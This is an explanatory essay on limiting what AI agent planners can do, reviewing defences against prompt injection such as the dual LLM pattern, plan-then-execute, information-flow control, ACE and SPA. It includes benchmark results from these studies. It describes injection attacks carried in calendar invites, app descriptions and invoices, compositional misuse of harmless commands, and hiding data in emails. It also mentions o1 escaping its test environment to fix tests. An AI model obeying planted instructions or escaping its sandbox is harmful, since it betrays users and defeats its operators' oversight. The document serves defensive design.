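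One can therefore accept much of this argument and still keep the planner away from actuators. For example, a coding agent that can search a company's files, read documentation and run tests in a sandbox chooses its own observations and experiments. The approach works less well where no good simulator exists. Branwen describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a reward. The new system accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and explained that it could "lead the users toward a different state". That gain depends on effects on real viewers, which are hard to simulate and are also what a critic would worry about.

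A simulator protects the outside world only if the planner has no route out of it. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions a case in which OpenAI's model o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. Read-only tools need similar care, because even a request for a web page can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

### An agent that can choose not to act

Branwen offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can do everything an advisory system does, since it can refrain from every action except communicating. It therefore performs as well as the tool where acting doesn't help, and can perform better where it does. This requires that the agent have enough data to learn to stop acting where action is unhelpful, and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by exploring where action is helpful.

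*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) proves a more exact version. It compares an offline planner, which receives a task description and returns a complete plan, with an online agent, which works through tools. Some tools only return information, and others change the situation. For any offline planner P, a developer could build an online agent that makes *c* read-only calls to collect the same description, runs P on it, carries out the *n* steps of P's plan and submits the result. This takes *c* + *n* + 1 calls. If the budget allows that many, the agent does at least as well as P.

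The proof shows that such an agent is possible, but real agents may not behave like it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four models on 50 tasks, such as placing hospital patients in suitable wards or distributing traffic among servers. Forty of the tasks had a solution. The best offline planner, GPT-4o with a prompt to reason before answering, solved 31 of them (77.5%). The best online agent, also using GPT-4o, solved 16 (40%). All four models did worse online. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised checking when unsure. About two-thirds of their runs on solvable tasks ended with an action that was impossible in the current state.

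The ten unsolvable tasks come closest to testing whether an agent refrains from acting when it should, because the right response was to declare the task impossible. The online agents did so in 10 of 120 runs. In about 90% of the other runs, they kept acting until they attempted an invalid action.

These results come from old models that were not trained for long reasoning. Each model ran only once per task, and one invalid action ended the run, so an agent could not learn from the failure. Newer models may do much better. The proof can't settle this, because it assumes the ability that the other side disputes. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a mediator, a reliable validator that intercepts invalid actions before they run. When they instead used a second call to the same model as a critic, the share of runs that ended in an invalid action fell only from 67% to 66%.

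The benefit of better models also depends on what causes the bad action. If the planner makes a mistake, training can improve its ability to judge when to hold back. A manipulated planner may lose that ability when it matters, because the attacker's text contains instructions to act. A planner with its own aims may recognise that its operators would want it to hold back, but act anyway. Giving an agent more possible actions improves the best result it could achieve, but also makes the worst possible result worse.

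If an agent learns when to stop by experiencing real consequences, its mistakes do damage while it learns. For example, it would learn not to delete a production database only after deleting one.

### When the next step depends on the last result

Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the example of a request to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. Nobody can list the steps before reading the email.

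Many other tasks only look like this. To put the highest-rated headphones under $200 into a shopping cart, an agent needs current prices and ratings, but a planner can write the program that compares them without seeing them. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of WebArena, a set of test tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum. The analysis classed 81% of the tasks as ones an ordinary program could complete. The other 19% needed a language model to interpret text along the way, as in summarising reviews, and none needed a new plan. The analysis assumed that each site had a complete set of documented functions. Benchmark tasks also need checkable answers, so they probably include fewer open-ended requests than real users make.

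Feedback is a reason to show the planner each result before it chooses the next step, but it isn't by itself a reason for direct control, since a mediator can check each step before it runs. Several experiments from 2026 compare agents that work step by step with agents that write the whole plan first. They measure what an agent loses by committing to a plan early, which is only one way to restrict a planner.

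Planning all the steps in advance loses almost no accuracy when the task is looking up facts. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, gave four models about 3,000 questions, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. In one version, the model chose a single search or database query at a time. In the other, it wrote out all the calls at once and made a new plan only if a call failed. Accuracy was similar in most settings, and the model typically read a third to a half as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, when it planned first.

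There were exceptions in both directions. On a dataset called GrailQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.5% when it planned first and 69.1% step by step. On multi-part questions about Wikipedia, Qwen3 scored 51.7% when it planned first and 61.5% step by step. Gemini did worse step by step partly because it repeated identical calls, which it did in 29% of GrailQA questions, compared with 2% when planning first. Del Rosario and colleagues had warned that step-by-step agents are prone to such repetition. In *Beyond ReAct*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that choosing one step at a time traps agents in moves that look good only locally, and they report state-of-the-art results on a tool-use benchmark with a model trained to plan the whole task. Otani and colleagues still expect working step by step to have an advantage in exploratory or very uncertain settings.

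By contrast, in the small pilot *VReAct* (2026), only 1 of 12 runs that followed an advance plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of 15 runs without one. The limit on steps may explain much of the gap. A plan with four subtasks left three steps for each, enough to retrieve a document, read it and finish, but not to search again.

Planning first does much worse when the agent has to operate a screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026) had a planner write a complete program before anything looked at the screen, with a branch for each possible cookie banner or missing button. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for tasks with well-defined software tools. Foerster and colleagues tested the method on 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already completed step by step. It succeeded on 31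 at the first attempt and on 62 at least once in five attempts. Their headline figure, that the method retains up to 57% of the original performance, allows five attempts. Repeated attempts are harmless on a test computer, but each failed attempt on a real account might send a stray message or change a setting.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap with newer models. The researchers ran 400 WebArena tasks five times with each of three models, including Claude Opus 5. Agents that worked step by step completed 55.12% of the runs, while agents that followed a program for the whole task completed 13.17%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the older GPT-5 wrote all the whole-task programs, but that seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

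Their own design completed 53.55% of the tasks. The planner writes a short new program at every step but never sees the untrusted parts of the page, and other software checks that the chosen action is permitted on its target before running it. The design used about 10% more tokens than the unrestricted agent and took about three times as long. This is probably the best evidence so far that an agent can keep most of the benefit of feedback without direct control, at least on ordinary web tasks and with handwritten rules that mark which content is untrusted.

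Chow and colleagues got the opposite ranking on a revised version of WebArena. Their planner, which wrote a program in advance, completed 77.8% of the tasks. A step-by-step agent with access to an API, a set of functions that software can call directly, completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. The advance planner was slower, taking 327 seconds per task compared with 87 for the API agent and 60 for the browser agent. It also got some feedback, because it could use restricted error reports to repair a failed program.

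The two WebArena studies differ in their tasks, models and methods, so the gap between 13% and 78% has no single cause, but documentation is probably a large part of it. In the test shop, the instructions for adding an item to the cart describe size and colour as optional, but for clothes and shoes the call fails without them. A step-by-step agent can discover this when the call fails, but a planner that writes its program beforehand needs the rule to be documented already. Chow and colleagues wrote this documentation by hand for every site. Most websites have nothing so complete, so an agent on an unfamiliar one still has to learn some rules by trial and error.

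## Interface minimisation

*Interface minimisation* means giving a planner fewer and less expressive commands, and less information. Restricting the commands limits what a bad plan can contain. An agent with a browser can click on anything a website shows, while an agent with only a function for adding items to the shopping cart can do nothing else. Restricting the information removes some of the text through which an outsider could cause a bad plan.

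### Fewer and narrower commands

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files. A typical request is to find all PDF files about tax and move them to a folder called Taxes. The simplest design gives the language model a command line, which accepts any command the operating system supports. This assistant could in principle handle every request, but it might also delete many files by mistake, and instructions hidden in a file could make it run an attacker's code.

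A narrower design offers a few commands whose arguments each have a type that software can check. For example, `move(file, folder)` might accept only the user's own documents and one of six folders. The type matters less than the number of values it allows, because an argument declared as "text" can hold anything, including another command. If only six values are possible, the developer can review them all in advance. Dehghantanha recommends rejecting every call that doesn't fit its declared form. When there are too many values to list, the developer can set other limits, such as permitted web domains or a maximum size.

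A template leaves one part of a command open and fixes the rest. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) describes an agent that tests computer networks for weaknesses. Its developers wrote many commands in advance, so for a standard scan the planner fills in only the address of the target machine. They argue that this greatly reduces the risk of incorrect commands, since the planner no longer has to supply the options of an obscure program. The planner can still enter the wrong address and scan a machine that belongs to someone else.

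### The action-selector pattern

The *action-selector pattern* of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues takes both reductions close to their limit. The model translates a plain-language request into one or more predefined actions. Ordinary software runs the actions, and nothing they return goes back to the model.

One example is a customer-service chatbot with three actions. It can fetch a link to the customer's last order, refer the customer to the password settings page, or refer them to the payment settings page. If a customer writes that a card has expired, the model picks the payment page and the software displays the link.

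The model never reads orders, files or web pages, so instructions hidden in them can't influence it. The customer's message can, but a hostile message can at most make the model choose wrongly among three harmless actions. This assumes that the software, not the model, determines which customer is logged in. If the model supplied the customer's name as an argument, a user could ask for someone else's order.

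The model also can't use one result to decide what to do next. In the file assistant, it could not open a document to see whether it was about tax, so the developer would have to build that check into a predefined command. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that the assistant would mostly lose its ability to search by meaning, which was the reason for using a language model.

### The context-minimisation pattern

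Sometimes a company wants the model to describe a result in words, so the result has to be in the model's context, the text it receives as input. The *context-minimisation pattern* removes the user's prompt from the context before the result is added. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds instructions meant to obtain a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for the latest offers. The system then deletes the message, including the discount instructions, and the model writes its reply from only the query and the results.

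This works better when less of the message can end up in the query. A query that contains only a car and a year has no room for an instruction. In the same paper's medical chatbot, the model summarises a patient's symptoms, a doctor or a database supplies a diagnosis, and the model explains the diagnosis to the patient. The summary has room for an instruction, which the model may have copied from the patient's message, so deleting only the message isn't enough. If the system deletes the summary too, the explanation can't respond to anything the patient said. Making the summary a form without free-text fields keeps most of the usefulness if the symptoms fit the form.

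A query can also be bad without containing any instructions. Another chatbot in the paper answers questions about medicines by highlighting passages in the official leaflet, so it shows only the leaflet's own words. A user could still get it to leave out the passage about who should not take the drug.

### Numbers and fixed choices instead of text

Some planners have to base decisions on untrusted text, such as reviews when an agent is choosing a product. In most of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' other four patterns, covered in the next section, a separate model reads this text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives that model no control over actions and lets it send the planner only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a preset list. In the paper's shopping agent, the planner receives only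 two scores from 0 to 10 for each review, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance, even if the review contains an instruction to leave the page.

They built three agents with and without this restriction.

| Agent | Tasks done, unrestricted | Tasks done, restricted | Attacks that succeed, unrestricted | Attacks that succeed, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
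| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and scheduling agents lost no successes, but the bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes. Instead of the bug report, it received a bug category, the expected size of the fix, the files and line numbers to look at, and a repair plan that another model had written from this information. Much of what a programmer needs is in the wording of the report. The bug-fixing agent also kept an unrestricted command line and could read the whole code repository, so its result of zero successful attacks holds only if nobody has planted instructions in the repository.

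The zeros refer only to injected instructions, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception through false content. A fake review can still earn a 10, and a misleading bug report can send the agent to the wrong file.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a looser interface that allows text in both directions. One language model strips unnecessary data from each outgoing tool call, and another removes suspected instructions from the tool's response. This suits more tasks than a score from 0 to 10, which can't contain an instruction, but its protection depends on the second model detecting the instructions it should remove.

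### PlanTwin

When a planner runs on a provider's servers, everything it reads also leaves the user's machine. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, describe a system that lets a remote model plan work on local files without seeing them. In their example, a developer asks for a security review of the authentication module and a comparison with the payment module. The project also contains live access keys and a history with developers' names. Software on the developer's machine converts all of this in four stages:

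1. It assigns each object to one of six kinds, such as code file or log, and notes its role and what a planner could use it for.
2. It removes names, addresses, file paths, keys and other identifying details.
3. It replaces exact values with coarse ones, so a file size becomes small, medium or large.
4. It writes what remains into a fixed form with no free text.

The planner sees two code files labelled as an authentication module and a payment module, an object labelled as a container of secrets, and some links between them. It answers with steps such as `security_audit(art_1)`. A local gatekeeper checks each step, runs it on the real files, and puts the result through stages 2 to 4 before returning it. A command as broad as `process_project` would leave the planner nothing to plan, while one as narrow as `read_line(art_1, 42)` would let it read a file line by line.

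Even coarse labels can identify a file. Yu and colleagues simulated an adversary who tries to match a description to the right file among 15 candidates. Guessing succeeded 6.6% of the time. Knowing the kind of file raised this to 33.5%, adding its role raised it to 78.6%, and the full description raised it to 94.1%. PlanTwin therefore gives each object a disclosure budget. Revealing the kind uses 0.5 points, the role 2, and each link to another object 3. The gatekeeper withholds any detail that would take an object over its limit. The matching test ran without budgets, so it shows why they are needed but doesn't measure how well they work. Kind and role together use only 2.5 points, so the budget would have to be tight to keep an adversary from learning both and matching files 78.6% of the time.

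To test planning, Yu and colleagues wrote 60 artificial tasks in ten fields, such as debugging and database administration. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 by how well its approved operations matched an expected list, with penalties for missing or extra operations.

| Planner | Sees the full environment | Sees only PlanTwin's description |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.808 |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.810 |
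| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.689 |

With PlanTwin, none of the passwords, keys and other sensitive items in the tasks reached the planner. A conventional filter that deletes recognisable personal data and keys gave better plans than PlanTwin (0.887 with Kimi), but it let through 16.5% of the sensitive items overall and 88% in coding tasks. The best small model that planned entirely on the local machine scored 0.567.

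The paper's main result, a loss of less than 2.2%, compares PlanTwin with versions of itself that skip some stages. The loss relative to a planner that sees everything ranges from about 1% for MiniMax to 17% for Gemini. The score measures the choice of operations, not whether the task is completed.

The budgets also run out with long use. When Yu and colleagues carried them over through 58 consecutive tasks, the average score barely fell, from 0.773 to 0.767, but the coding score fell from 0.753 to 0.520, and eight objects disappeared from the planner's view. An operator could reset the budgets periodically, but the provider could then collect more details about each file after every reset.

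### Forty-two commands and 131 million plans

Suppose an inspection robot can go to any of 12 regions or inspect any of 30 objects. A safety engineer could review all 42 possible commands in an afternoon and remove any that are never acceptable, such as entering the chemical store.

With *n* commands there are *n*ᵏ possible plans of *k* steps, so this robot has 42⁵, or about 131 million, five-step plans. Reading one per second without a break would take more than four years. Cutting the commands from 42 to 21 divides the number of five-step plans by 32, but still leaves about 4 million.

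Reviewing single commands can settle whether the robot may ever enter the kitchen, but not whether it may do so straight after the isolation ward, with germs on its wheels. A single rule can exclude every plan that contains this pair of steps, which saves reviewers from reading 131 million plans, but someone has to think of the pair first. A patient team could go through all 1,764 ordered pairs of the robot's commands, but there are 74,088 ordered triples.

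### Harmless commands that combine into harm

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a file assistant that has committed itself to using only two commands, `find` to search and `mv` to move files. An injected instruction could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. *AGATE* (2026) calls this a compositional attack. Each operation can be legitimate, and the harm depends on their order, their arguments and what the user has authorised.

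Commands that only read data can still be harmful in combination. *Mind the GAP* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks up a patient list and then a medication database. Each lookup is allowed, but the model can combine the results to work out something it should not reveal. The paper also cites earlier work in which attacks built from individually harmless tool calls succeeded more than 90% of the time.

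*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) measured how much a permission has to specify to stop such misuse. The test used actions that a banking agent had proposed, plus added actions that used a permission at the wrong stage of a task or again after it had run out. A permission that named only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorised actions. When it also specified where the arguments had to come from, 85% got through. Further tying it to a stage of the task reduced this to 45%, and then limiting the number of uses reduced it to 6%. Every version allowed all the legitimate actions. The percentages depend on the mix of violations chosen, but in this test most of the protection came from rules about when and how often a command could run, which a list of permitted commands doesn't contain.

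### Arguments that can carry anything

The robot's 42 commands are easy to count because every destination and object comes from a fixed list. Each command carries at most 5.4 bits of information. If the robot could also send a message of 1,000 characters, using only letters and spaces, that message could carry up to about 4,755 bits, which is enough for a password, a threat or a set of instructions to another agent.

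Short arguments can be dangerous too. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill. A planted message gives a different account number, and the agent sends the correct amount to the wrong person. Removing unneeded tools doesn't prevent this, because the task needs the payment tool. In their comparison, a defence that removed unneeded tools stopped many attacks that relied on an extra tool but was noticeably weaker against attacks that changed an argument. Their own system also checks where sensitive arguments come from. When they switched that check off in a test with Llama 3.3, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

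A company can replace the account number with a choice from a list of approved suppliers, although the list won't cover a new supplier. No such list exists for the body of an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a manipulated assistant could hide private data there in non-printing characters, which even a vigilant user might miss when approving the message.

### Tasks that nobody foresaw

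A fixed list of tools or permissions leaves out some that the agent needs. In one set of tests, the defence that removes unneeded tools reduced successful attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to 1.5%, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 48.3% instead of 66.3%. Li and colleagues' system avoids most of this loss by letting a separate model add a missing permission partway through a task. Without that feature, the agent with Llama 3.3 completed about a fifth fewer tasks under attack (35.8% instead of 44.3%), which was worse than the 40.1% it completed with no defence. The rate of successful attacks hardly changed, at 4.8% without the feature and 5.1% with it.

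The loss is smaller where people keep asking for the same things. A furniture shop can read its chatbot's refused requests every week and add the missing actions. Each addition needs review and increases the number of possible action sequences, so an interface that grows with every complaint gradually loses the advantage of being small. A short list of actions is probably never adequate for a general assistant whose users might ask for anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this and advise developers to build agents for particular applications.

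### Which bad actions it reduces

Narrow commands protect against many planner errors. A planner can't delete a thousand files by accident if no command deletes files, though it can still move the wrong one. Withholding information from the planner can cause more errors, because it then has to guess more, as the planner without tools did in the server-maintenance experiment by Wang and colleagues.

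Restricting the planner's input is the stronger measure against manipulation. If no untrusted text reaches the planner, an outsider can only feed it false values, not instructions. PlanTwin's planner gets much of this protection as a side effect of the system's privacy measures, although a malicious file could still cause the local software to mislabel it.

A planner with aims of its own can misuse its commands without anyone injecting an instruction. A short list of commands still limits what it can do, and a planner that sees only coarse labels will find it harder to locate a useful credential or tell which file matters most. But it can search sequences of permitted commands for one that serves its aims, and the engineer who approved the robot's 42 commands has not reviewed those sequences.

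## Fixing the plan before untrusted data is read

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner doesn't work when the task is to read the text and then act. For such tasks, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The model may still summarise the text or extract a date from it, but by then it must have no tool that could leak private data or damage anything. Its output also has to be safe for whatever uses it next, so a summary must not contain a link that carries private data to an attacker.

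In a June 2025 post about the paper, the programmer Simon Willison supports the principle by assuming, as Dehghantanha does, that a model will follow every injected instruction. This is pessimistic, since models ignore many of them, but it means the designer does not have to estimate how many.

A system can satisfy the principle by choosing which tools to call before it reads any untrusted data. The planner works from the user's request alone, so the list of actions is fixed before a calendar entry or web page arrives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe four patterns that use this idea or a similar one. (Their action-selector pattern, covered in the previous section, is stricter because it returns nothing to the model.) All four trust the user's request, so they don't protect a user who unknowingly pastes in an attacker's instruction.

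### One task in four designs

Suppose a user asks an agent to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", but a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation containing an instruction to forward private mail. An agent that chooses each step after reading the last result might obey that instruction.

In the *plan-then-execute pattern*, the model first writes the two calls from the opening section, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe, leaving the body of the email blank. Software makes the first call and gives the calendar entries to the model, which fills in the body. The stranger's instruction reaches the model only at this point, too late to add a call or change the address. Security engineers call this protection of the sequence of steps *control-flow integrity*. The instruction can still change the body in any way, for example by adding a link to a fake login page.

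The attacker's influence therefore depends on what the plan leaves blank. If the user had asked to send the schedule to whoever is leading the first meeting, the address would have come from the calendar, and the stranger could have supplied it.

In the *map-reduce pattern*, software gives each document to a separate model without tools, then combines the models' short answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. For each file, a separate model answers yes or no to whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can at most cause a false yes for itself, and an attacker could also get a yes by sending a real invoice. In the schedule example, each model could decide whether one calendar entry is relevant to the boss. The stranger's entry might then be included, but it couldn't cause the budget meeting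 to be left out.

The combining step can be ordinary code, or it can be a language model with tools if software first checks that every answer has a harmless form, such as a number. In the invoice example, a language model writes and sends the final email. If that model opened the selected files to describe them, the injected text would reach a model with tools, so it must attach the files without reading them.

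Map-reduce is a special case of the *dual LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern uses a *privileged* model, which receives the user's request and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model, which reads that text but has no tools. An orchestrator, which is ordinary software, stores each result under a name such as `$VAR1`. To email John Doe a schedule, for example, the privileged model requests the calendar and receives only the name of the variable that holds the entries, `$VAR1`. It has the quarantined model turn them into a readable schedule, `$VAR2`, then requests an email to John Doe with `$VAR2` as the body. The orchestrator inserts the real text only when it makes the tool call.

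The privileged model doesn't have to plan everything in advance, because it sees only variable names, which contain nothing an attacker wrote. But an attacker can still change the body of the email and anything else the quarantined model extracts. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model finds an email address in untrusted text, and the privileged model passes the address to the email tool as a variable. An attacker who controls the text can't cause an extra email to be sent, but can choose who receives this one.

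A designer may want the privileged model to see a little more than a name. For a programming agent that needs outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert the documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wonders whether even that is safe. His counterexample, the 29-character name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, alludes to a command that deletes files.

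In the *code-then-execute pattern*, the planner writes a complete program. Here the program would read the calendar, call a model without tools to format the entries, and email the result to John Doe. A program can also contain loops and conditions, which make more tasks possible but can let an attacker influence which steps run and how often. For example, if the program accepts new invitations whenever the afternoon looks free, a planted calendar entry can determine whether it accepts them, even though the planner wrote both branches.

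| Pattern | Who chooses the tool calls | Who reads the calendar | What the planted instruction can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The planner, before any reading | The same model, when it fills in the blank | The body of the email |
| Map-reduce | The planner or developer, before any reading | One model per entry, without tools | Whether its own entry appears |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model that sees only variable names | A quarantined model without tools | The body of the email |
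| Code-then-execute | The planner, as a finished program | A model without tools, called by the program | The body, and which branch runs if there are branches |

For this task, code-then-execute protects the email no better than plan-then-execute. Its advantage is that, before anything runs, ordinary software can trace where every value in the program comes from and where it will go.

### Information-flow control

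*Information-flow control* attaches a label to each piece of data and checks that label wherever the data goes. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning described the mathematics in 1976. Suppose the labels are sets of topics. A bank statement has the label {financial} and a diary entry has {personal}, so a text that draws on both gets {financial, personal}. Each tool has a clearance, also a set of topics. Data with label *L* may go to a tool with clearance *C* only if *L* ⊆ *C*, meaning the clearance includes every topic in the label. An email tool cleared for {personal} may receive the diary entry but not the combined text.

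Mathematicians call such a system of labels a *lattice* because any two labels have a smallest label that covers both and a largest label that both cover, here their union and intersection. The checker uses the union whenever a program combines data, so a label can only grow as data passes through the program.

A program can leak part of a secret without copying it, for example by writing 0 into another variable if the secret's first digit is 0, and 1 if it isn't. Anyone who reads that variable learns whether the digit is 0. The checker therefore adds the label of the condition to everything the program writes inside the branch. A loop can also hide a leak. If it sends a variable over the network and then loads bank details into the same variable, the first pass is harmless, but the second sends the bank details. So the checker goes through the loop repeatedly until the labels stop changing.

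### ACE

*ACE*, which Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, combines a fixed plan with information-flow control. It covers assistants that use third-party apps, and it assumes that an attacker controls at least one installed app, including the app's description of itself. An ordinary planner reads these descriptions to choose its tools, so an attacker can influence the plan before the first tool call.

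They demonstrated three attacks on IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each app in isolation. In all three, a user wants to compare the fares of two ride services, and one service's app is malicious. The first attack aimed to stop the task before the honest app could answer, the second to make the assistant report an inflated fare for the honest app, and the third to keep the honest app out of the plan.

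ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, handles a request in four stages:

1. **Abstract plan.** A language model sees only the user's request and, optionally, a trusted description of the setting. It invents the apps that it would like to have, each with a name, a description, and types for its inputs and outputs. For a request to summarise a file, it might invent a document loader and a summariser. A further call to the model writes a program that uses these imaginary apps, in a restricted version of the programming language Python. The planner doesn't know which apps the user has installed, so none of them can influence the program.
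2. **Matching.** Software shortlists the installed apps whose descriptions resemble those of the imaginary ones. For each pair, a model decides whether the installed app can do the job and how to convert its inputs and outputs. It judges each pair separately, so one app's description can't argue against another app.
3. **Static check.** The information-flow checker examines the whole program before it runs. In the paper's example, a program loads bank details and passes them to an email app that has no clearance for financial data, so ACE rejects it. If no combination of installed apps passes, the task ends with an error.
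4. **Isolated execution.** Each app runs in its own container, a kind of sandbox, with only the permissions that the app needs. The program runs in another container and can't call apps itself. It asks an orchestrator, which runs the app, checks that the output has the declared type and returns it.

When several installed apps fit, ACE prefers the plan that needs fewer privileges. The earlier version, *ACE* (2025), explains that this applies only when one plan's privileges are a strict subset of the other's, so ACE has no preference between a plan that needs only network access and one that needs only file access.

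All three attacks failed against ACE. In one test, the malicious app returned a sentence where the program expected a number. The user got the legitimate app's fare of 51.4 and a type error in place of the malicious app's fare. The type check would not have caught a false fare if the app had returned it as a number.

Whichever language model it used, ACE never called an attacker's app on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases with instructions planted in app outputs. It called the right app without an error for 85.3% of user requests with GPT-4o and o3-mini combined, 83.6% with GPT-4o alone, and about 60% with either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. These figures are weak evidence of usefulness because the apps are trivial simulations and the test doesn't check whether their output is correct.

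On Agent Security Bench, a similar test, attackers' apps ran in 3 of 2,000 trials. They ran because they offered something the planner had requested, such as market analysis, not because of the injected instructions. Li, Mallick and colleagues don't count these cases as violations, which is fair for a test of prompt injection. But the cases show that an attacker can get an app into the plan by describing it well, and then only the flow check and the container limit what the app can do.

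The LangChain tool-use suite better measures the loss in completed tasks, because it compares the final result with a correct answer. Two of its task sets involve typing a word letter by letter, one with a single tool and the other with 26. The third involves answering questions about a small database with 17 tools.

| Tasks completed correctly | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o with o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
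| Typing with one tool | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Typing with 26 tools | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Database questions | 81.0% | 85.7% | 66.7% |

ACE failed on about a fifth of the tasks with many tools and on a third of the database questions with one pair of models. Newer models would probably fail less often. A request took between 11 and 48 seconds on average and cost between 1 and 55 US cents. The matching stage can require a model call for every pair of imaginary and installed apps, so a user with many apps pays more.

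ACE's privacy protection depends on the user correctly labeling every source of information, because the checker won't detect a leak from a mislabeled source. Li, Mallick and colleagues can't prove that the checker catches every forbidden flow, because Python's behavior is too complex. They don't address apps that break out of their containers. ACE also treats each request separately, so it can't use what it found in earlier ones.

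### Agents that remember

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the design to agents that keep data between requests. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details, then asks it on Tuesday to pay the invoice. An attacker has put an instruction and a false account number into the invoice. If the agent stores the text and shows it to the planner on Tuesday, the instruction can influence Tuesday's plan. Even if the planner ignores the instruction, the money may go to the wrong account.

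SPA runs the planner once per request, before any tool runs. The planner writes a complete plan from six kinds of step: retrieve a stored item, call a tool, have a quarantined model process text, show something to the user, branch, or loop. After the plan has run, SPA stores each result as a value, a security label, and a description that includes the item's format and what it represents. On later requests, the planner may see the description but not the value or label. For example, the planner might see that details of an Acme invoice exist and write "retrieve this item and pay it" without seeing the invoice.

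That deals with the instruction but not with the false account number. SPA therefore gives each value two labels. *Confidentiality* measures how secret the value is, as in ACE, and *integrity* measures how far the system trusts its source. When a step combines values with labels (*c*₁, *i*₁) and (*c*₂, *i*₂), the result gets the stricter confidentiality and the lower integrity. (If neither label is above the other, SPA uses the lattice to find one that covers both cases.) A value *s* may flow to a destination *d* only if

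*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ≤ *I*(*s*).

The destination must have enough clearance, and the value must be as trustworthy as the destination requires. The invoice came from outside, so its account number has low integrity. The number keeps that label when the quarantined model extracts it and when SPA stores it overnight. If the operator has set the payment tool to require high integrity, the checker rejects Tuesday's plan before any money moves.

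It would also reject the plan if the invoice were genuine, because the label records where the number came from, not whether it is correct. SPA therefore completes fewer tasks. Girrens and Wang tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software, with 949 attack runs. They then split each task into two to five successive requests to test the memory. "Hidden tools" in the table means that the planner writes its plan with made-up tools, which SPA then matches to real ones, as in ACE.

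| Version of SPA | Single requests: tasks done | Single requests: attacks that succeed | Several requests: tasks done | Several requests: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| With flow control | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Hidden tools | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Hidden tools and flow control | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

The "tasks done" figures come from runs without attacks. In the single-request test, flow control prevented 4 successful attacks out of 949 and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The test included few attacks of the kind that flow control is meant to stop, so it may understate the benefit. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack mainly plants instructions in tool outputs and hardly tests false values that do damage days later. Every version in the table fixes the plan first, so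 the figures don't show how often the same model would have obeyed the planted instructions without that protection.

The low scores with hidden tools contrast with ACE's results. About three-quarters of the runs with hidden tools ended because SPA couldn't match an imaginary tool to an installed one. The planner was GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and AgentDojo's tasks are more varied than typing letters, so ACE's results may not carry over to a messier set of tools.

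The memory worked fairly well. With only a fixed plan, later requests retrieved the right stored item in 95.4% of the cases where an earlier request had stored one. The rate falls to 80.1% if cases with nothing stored count as misses. Hiding the stored values from the planner lowered task completion only slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5%.

Girrens and Wang suggest ways to recover some of the lost tasks. An operator could set a different integrity requirement for each argument, so that a payment tool accepts an amount or reference number from an outside source, but not an account number. A check could also raise a value's integrity. For example, if software confirmed that the account number matched the one on file for Acme, the genuine invoice could go through.

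### Poisoned tool descriptions

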